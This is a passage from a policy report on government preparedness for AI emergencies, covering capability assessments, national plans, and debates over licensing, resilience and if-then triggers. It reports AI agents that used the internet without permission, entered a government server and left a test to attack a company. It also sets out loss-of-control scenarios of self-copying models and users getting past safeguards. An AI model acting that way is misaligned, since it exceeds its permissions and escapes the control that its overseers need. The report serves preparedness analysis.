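The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. But under the rule that counts only major effects, bringing institutions together scored 0.04, while cutting off access scored 0.32. Coordination helps a little in nearly every crisis but rarely ends one, so a government also needs some capabilities that it may seldom use.

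Existing institutions did better in the cyber scenarios than in those about loss of control. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 36% for cyber and 62% for loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential, so a government that had built half of them might gain little.

The pilot is too small to prove much. It left out 80% of the capabilities, and two ratings are too few to measure how much experts disagree. The research team both wrote the scenarios and did the rating, and many of the judgements concern things no government has ever tried. Mengesha and colleagues hold their ranking "lightly" and present the numbers as an illustration. The pilot does show that a small team can use the method, though the full version, with 28 scenarios, would require 1,820 judgements from anyone who rated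 everything.

The result for cyber also assumes that the government is competent. Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email gives some reason to doubt that assumption. A government using the method would have to check separately whether its existing institutions worked.

The method identifies what to build but not when to use it. Escalation criteria could partly determine when to act, but many of the actions would also depend on legal powers that governments are still debating. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive first steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which companies and foreign regulators officials already know well enough to call.

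### The plans and exercises that exist

Much of this work goes back to a study of the US federal government, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024). They imagined three emergencies: an AI system that escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They asked how the government would find out about each one and what it could do. At the time, the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI.

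Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including a dedicated emergency unit, response plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a hotline staffed by people who understood AI. In their first scenario, worried employees at an AI company do not know whom in government to contact. Something similar could have happened in May 2026, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission. A hotline would have helped only if someone on that team had thought the incident serious enough to report. Wasil and colleagues also proposed placing government inspectors inside AI companies, as happens at nuclear plants. An inspector could have asked about the agent without waiting for a call.

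A 2025 report by RAND, an American research institute, developed the loss-of-control scenario further by setting out steps for detecting, escalating and containing such an event. It gave an important role to companies that rent out computing power, which could look for signs that a model was copying itself and cut off the hardware it was using. This could be done even if the developer had lost control of the model, but only on computers owned by companies that cooperated.

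In Britain, the National Capabilities Assessment tests how well the government could respond to emergencies in general. The 2026 round covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and a red team looked for weaknesses in the assessment for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only current route to preparing the country for an AI emergency, because Britain's risk register treats AI as a long-term trend rather than a sudden danger. They also found that no department was responsible for identifying which capabilities such an emergency would require.

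Australia has chosen to deal with AI incidents through its existing crisis framework. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors warn that officials would probably fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents. The framework defines those as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. That definition would not cover a chatbot that coached someone in making a biological weapon. Grundy and Sadler want a separate plan that sets out who may restrict a model or pause a service, and that puts AI developers and data-centre operators in contact with officials before an incident.

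The Medicare breach supports half of Grundy and Sadler's argument. It fitted the definition of a cyber incident well, so a new category would have made little difference. But the cyber arrangements did not bring in the right people quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. A contact list would have fixed that without a separate plan. Their argument is stronger for emergencies that involve no break-in.

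Few countries seem to have practised for an AI emergency. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed public documents from 24 countries up to the end of August. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only around 40% had them for emergency response and recovery. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and under 30% for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. The assessment could have missed secret drills, and arrangements that exist on paper may not work in practice.

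Governments have published very little about how any AI emergency exercises in 2025 and 2026 went. National AI institutes held a joint exercise in July 2025, but it tested AI agents rather than officials. The closest thing to a published result is a desk exercise in which researchers tried the escalation criteria on ten past incidents. Its finding about missing data suggests that a useful drill would have to include the developers.

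Simple drills can be worthwhile. If someone in the Australian government had sent a test message to Services Australia's security inbox one evening and timed the reply, they could have discovered that nobody checked the inbox every day.

### What the influenza plans got wrong

Britain had a plan for pandemic influenza, which was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020. But officials did not prepare for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, which was a defining feature of COVID-19. This mistake undermined any measure that relied on finding and isolating people who looked ill. Mengesha and colleagues say it made the response "ineffective", which is too sweeping because the response included mass vaccination within a year.

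Some preparations for influenza, such as hospital beds, protective equipment and a list of laboratories that can run tests, are also useful against a different disease. The parts of a plan most likely to fail are those that depend on a particular feature of the expected threat, and AI plans can have the same weakness. Suspending attackers' accounts would have worked against the spies who used Claude in 2025, but it would not stop attackers who use an open-weight model. Investigators following a plan that assumed a human attacker would have looked for a hacker in July 2026, when the intruders were OpenAI's own agents.

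A bad plan may be worse than none if officials come to believe that they have dealt with a risk because of it. Plans also go out of date. America's planning scenarios from the mid-2000s still shaped its list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to revise their scenarios whenever agreed warning signs appear. For cyber-attacks, one such sign could be an open-weight model that matches the best closed model from six months earlier.

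We cannot tell from the pandemic how much difference the influenza plan made, because we cannot observe how Britain would have responded without it. There is somewhat better evidence about contacts. The think tank Chatham House studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19, and found that responders to all three had to build their networks during the crisis. The three crises had little in common, so responders probably need to know whom to call even when planners have predicted the wrong threat. After the COVID-19 pandemic, an official review of Britain's risk assessment recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and looking more closely at how one failure leads to another.

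## The case for responding after the fact, and the replies

People disagree about restricting developers before their models have harmed anyone, though hardly anyone objects to emergency preparations such as a contact list or a monitored security inbox. Some investors, officials and researchers would rather wait for evidence of harm, make those responsible pay for it, and focus on defences that work against any attacker.

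### The case for waiting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that nobody has a sound way to calculate the chance of an AI disaster. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past records, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. AI risk has no such records or rules, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think such contested beliefs do not justify limiting people's freedom.

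David Sacks, who now chairs Trump's council of science advisers, was blunter in a September interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*: "I think this is becoming a panic."

Attacks have risen much more slowly than the discovery of flaws since April, which gives the sceptics some support. But forecasters can also underestimate progress, and Mythos Preview arrived months ahead of the trend. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to wait only if waiting too long would do less harm than acting unnecessarily.

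Narayanan and Kapoor also expected developers to catch badly behaved systems through ordinary caution. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take this too literally and steal them. Its makers would redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's experimental model behaved rather like that robot when it entered an Australian government server to look for health statistics. No customer had adopted the model, which fits the argument. But it could already reach other people's systems during training, before anyone had shown it to be reliable at anything.

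Early laws can also address the wrong problem. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to lock in categories while a technology is still changing. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would cover software that only reads scanned forms. California's SB 53 had a similar fault, because its definition of a critical incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

Sacks objects to thresholds based on computing power. One proposal would apply safety rules to models trained with 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. On 30 November Sacks argued that this would burden small developers with costs that large laboratories could easily absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This is a good reason to base the threshold on what a model can do, though somebody would then have to test the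 model.

Restrictions also keep models from people who would use them well. The most capable American hacking models are available to a few hundred approved organisations, and ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that nobody who draws up such a list can know who will be attacked next. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a company that used an open-weight model during an attack to do "in hours what would usually take days". In *An open letter* from June, security specialists complained that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were so strict that colleagues joked about them on launch day.

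In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a recorded conversation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that AI could transform healthcare and that many of the biggest obstacles to progress are institutional. If so, delaying new models also hurts patients, who wait longer for better treatment. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody reports a cure that came late. They would be small if officials held a model for a few weeks to check its hacking skills, but could be large under an approval process with no deadline.

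Sacks thinks existing law already holds developers accountable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down, but should stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. The EU has strengthened product liability by extending its strict-liability rules to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so a producer that was not careless can still owe compensation for a defective program.

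Liability works best when victims can identify the company responsible and that company can afford to pay. It would do little about an anonymous attacker using a Chinese open-weight model, or a disaster that cost more than the developer was worth. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to rules based on predicted risks, but they note that causation can be hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

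Opponents of early restrictions also worry about who would control them. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen warned against a government-protected cartel "insulated from market competition due to incorrect claims of AI risk", as The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reported. In September, Sacks similarly accused the two companies of wanting relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Andreessen's firm invests in AI and would profit from light regulation, but large developers can also profit from rules that only they can afford to follow.

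The history of encryption partly supports this worry. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that writes exploits can help its users attack other people.

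### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Like Sacks, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing, but they want governments to do a great deal before harm appears. Their approach, which they call resilience, is to improve society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction".

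*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) defended this approach six weeks after the Mythos announcement. It replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was a normal technology. Thompson thought that abilities that surprised even developers could justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling dangerous products.

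Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. The American export order of June had all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that computer security has already survived a similar change. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, have long found flaws on a scale that people cannot match. Anyone can download them, yet they mostly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to a model might help briefly, but say that if open models catch up within months, the urgent task is to strengthen defences before then.

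The comparison with fuzzers is weaker for models that also build exploits. A fuzzer typically shows that a program crashes and leaves an expert to work out how to attack it. Mythos Preview could do much of that expert's work, which helps attackers most against organisations that patch slowly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that the new models have greatly sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that hospitals, schools and power grids face real risk.

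They also acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money, which the US federal government is not known for doing well. A president can restrict a company much more quickly. Their preferred policy therefore depends on something they think the government does badly, although a licensing agency would need competent staff too.

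People can support resilience without thinking of AI as an ordinary technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls that view "deeply wrong" but says the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct, because America must not slow its defenders while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### Why cyber may have been the easy case

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy problem because companies that controlled important software could use the model privately and patch flaws before attackers found them. They think other dangers would be harder to handle with a late response.

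| Danger | What a government needs | Why acting late is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Vaccines, disease surveillance, protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | These take a long time to develop or build |
| A developer releases a dangerous open model | Tests suited to open models, and defences that work after release | Nobody can recall the copies |
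| Advanced chips run short when the military depends on AI | Export limits and more computing capacity in allied countries | The chips may already be abroad |

In the chip case, the government would have made the important decisions months or years before the shortage. Leicht and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that some critics consider electricity the real bottleneck, and that strict limits could alienate allies and leave America with more chips than it could power. They therefore suggest preparing flexible rules that officials could tighten if chips became scarce.

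They expect an unprepared government to either ban a frightening new model or accept it. If civilian agencies have no tests or standards for the model, the security services can easily persuade political leaders to ban it. If the model is already on thousands of computers, a ban may no longer work, and society has to live with the model.

A crackdown can also discourage developers from warning the government in future. A developer that finds a dangerous biological capability might "think twice" about telling officials who could respond by shutting down its product. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the result "governance by streetlight", because the government deals with whatever it happens to see and misses what companies conceal.

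Events in 2026 support both halves of the argument. In June the government stopped a model worldwide before it had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. The main American assessment of GLM-5.3 came too late to affect its release.

But cyber is harder than calling it the easy case suggests, because most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November still had no patch. This strengthens the case for starting early, since defenders needed more time than they had even on the supposedly easy problem.

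Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried about biology. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills as well as information from a chatbot. Governments can therefore screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials now, without controlling AI models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also want DNA screening. The two pairs mainly disagree about whether to add checks on the model as another barrier.

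Officials who wait for a crisis will not necessarily use the evidence from it to write better rules. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blogger writing as gabsherm argues that Congress usually responds to a crisis by passing proposals drafted before it. The American bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a Treasury proposal from before the crash. Many ideas in a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents came from a commission that had published its recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

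The blogger's other example, the PATRIOT Act, is less reassuring. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the act within weeks. People who want sweeping powers can also benefit from drafting proposals early. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore advise libertarians to prepare narrow measures of their own. They note that even Sacks has called the cyber risks from Mythos "more on the real side".

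### Reviewing or licensing models before release

Licensing would reverse the burden of proof by requiring a developer to satisfy officials before releasing a model. Kevin Hassett suggested a similar approach on 6 May, using drug approval as a comparison. He wanted developers to release models that might create vulnerabilities only "after they've been proven safe", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

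The Food and Drug Administration requires a company to show, usually through trials on patients, that a drug is safe and effective for a particular use. A similar system for AI would have a clear advantage over enforcement after the fact, because officials could stop an open model before anyone could download it. It could also give developers the clear rules and right of appeal that Anthropic lacked in June.

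Critics doubt the comparison with drugs. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that "AI models are not drugs" and that assessing their risks is hard. A drug trial measures how often a known dose harms patients, whereas a model has countless uses, and some users will deliberately search for the most harmful one. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite extensive testing beforehand. A licence could therefore show that a model had passed certain tests, but could hardly prove it safe.

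The comparison also described a much stricter policy than the one the White House was drafting. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, the May draft's only mandatory provision directed the Attorney General to prosecute people who used AI to break into computers. Developers' cooperation was voluntary, and the final order kept it that way. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes this as a sign that people who want faster AI development still dominate policy.

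Licensing in the United States might also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, meaning that officials block expression before publication. American courts seldom allow prior restraints. But Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, so the outcome of a case is hard to predict.

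Narayanan and Kapoor add that criminals can ignore licences, while honest competitors may leave the market. If many businesses then depended on a few approved models, one weakness could affect them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Leicht and Phillips-Robins favour some government review but point out that checks before release miss models that a company uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal model of this kind.

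A government could instead license the users. George Franco, a retired US Army officer, proposes this in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). People who worked with the most dangerous models would need training, background checks and psychological screening, and two of them might have to approve a sensitive task together. This could suit a hosted model with a few hundred users, but it would not work for a model that anyone can download. A small hospital might also struggle to get its only technician approved in time.

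### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment avoids some of these problems by linking an action to evidence that does not exist yet. A company or government promises to take a particular step if a test shows a particular capability. For example, a government could decide that if an open model completes an attack on a defended test network in three of ten attempts, its cyber agency must warn every hospital the same day and pay for night-time security staff for 90 days.

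People can agree to this without agreeing on how likely the capability is. Those who think it will never appear should expect to give up little by making the promise. The promise also lets officials set the limits of the response before they are frightened. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues for building the state's capacity before it is needed, and warns that waiting for uncertainty to resolve "carries its own risks".

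The trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert H hours. If that time horizon doubles every d months, testers check it every I months, and the response takes L months to prepare, the trigger should be no higher than

H / 2^((L + I) / d)

In February, AISI estimated that the doubling time for hacking was 4.7 months. The other figures below are invented, including the eight-hour threshold for danger and the three months between tests.

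| Response | Time to prepare | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Take hospital servers off the internet and arrange night cover | 6 months | About 2 hours |
| The same, allowing for a model seven months ahead of the trend | 6 months | About 45 minutes |
| Replace old hospital equipment | 24 months | About 9 minutes |

A two-hour trigger could be useful, because a model reaching it would be good evidence of approaching danger. A model reaching a nine-minute trigger would be weak evidence, so officials might as well start replacing the equipment now. The same reasoning applies to vaccines and stockpiles, although nobody has a comparable time horizon for biological weapons. If-then commitments therefore suit measures that are quick to start but costly or intrusive, such as restricting a model, while slow, harmless preparations should not have to wait for a trigger.

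Someone must also be able to enforce a promise, since developers have already dropped or ignored voluntary ones. A developer could avoid a trigger by testing less, so outsiders would need to run some of the tests. Even with honest testing, no one would have learned from a threshold for hacking skill that OpenAI's agents would leave their test and attack a real company.

### Where the views part

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on three questions, and future evidence could change a reasonable person's answer to each.

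| Question | Evidence for waiting | Evidence for acting earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Can society undo the harm? | Hospitals recover within days from attacks that use open models, and DNA suppliers catch dangerous test orders | Losses keep growing at organisations that cannot patch, or testers obtain dangerous DNA despite screening |
| How much warning will there be? | New capabilities arrive when trends predict, and officials learn of them months before release | Another model arrives far ahead of the trend, or officials first hear of a danger from a victim |
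| Can the state be trusted with standing powers? | Officials punish companies they dislike, hide their reasons or keep renewing temporary orders | Officials publish their evidence, treat similar models alike and let orders expire |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's cyber ranges, will test reversibility. If serious attacks do not rise much over the next year, Narayanan and Kapoor's position will look stronger. The result will be hard to interpret if defenders improve greatly in the meantime, and it will be weak evidence about biological weapons, which can kill people before any defence is ready.

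The evidence on warning time is mixed, since the trend before Mythos correctly indicated the danger but not when it would arrive. Warnings could become much shorter if AI begins to train its own successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people expect this as early as next summer, but they reject the view that it is too late for policy. Officials could measure how much warning they get by recording when they first see evidence of a capability and when the public gets the model.

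The June order is good reason to distrust the US government with emergency powers, because officials singled out one company and published little evidence. But they had no special power over AI and used an export rule written for other purposes. Refusing to pass a narrow emergency law would leave that broader power in place. The narrow law would be safer if it also stopped officials from using the export rule instead. If they still found a way around it, the sceptics would have a strong case against giving them any more power.
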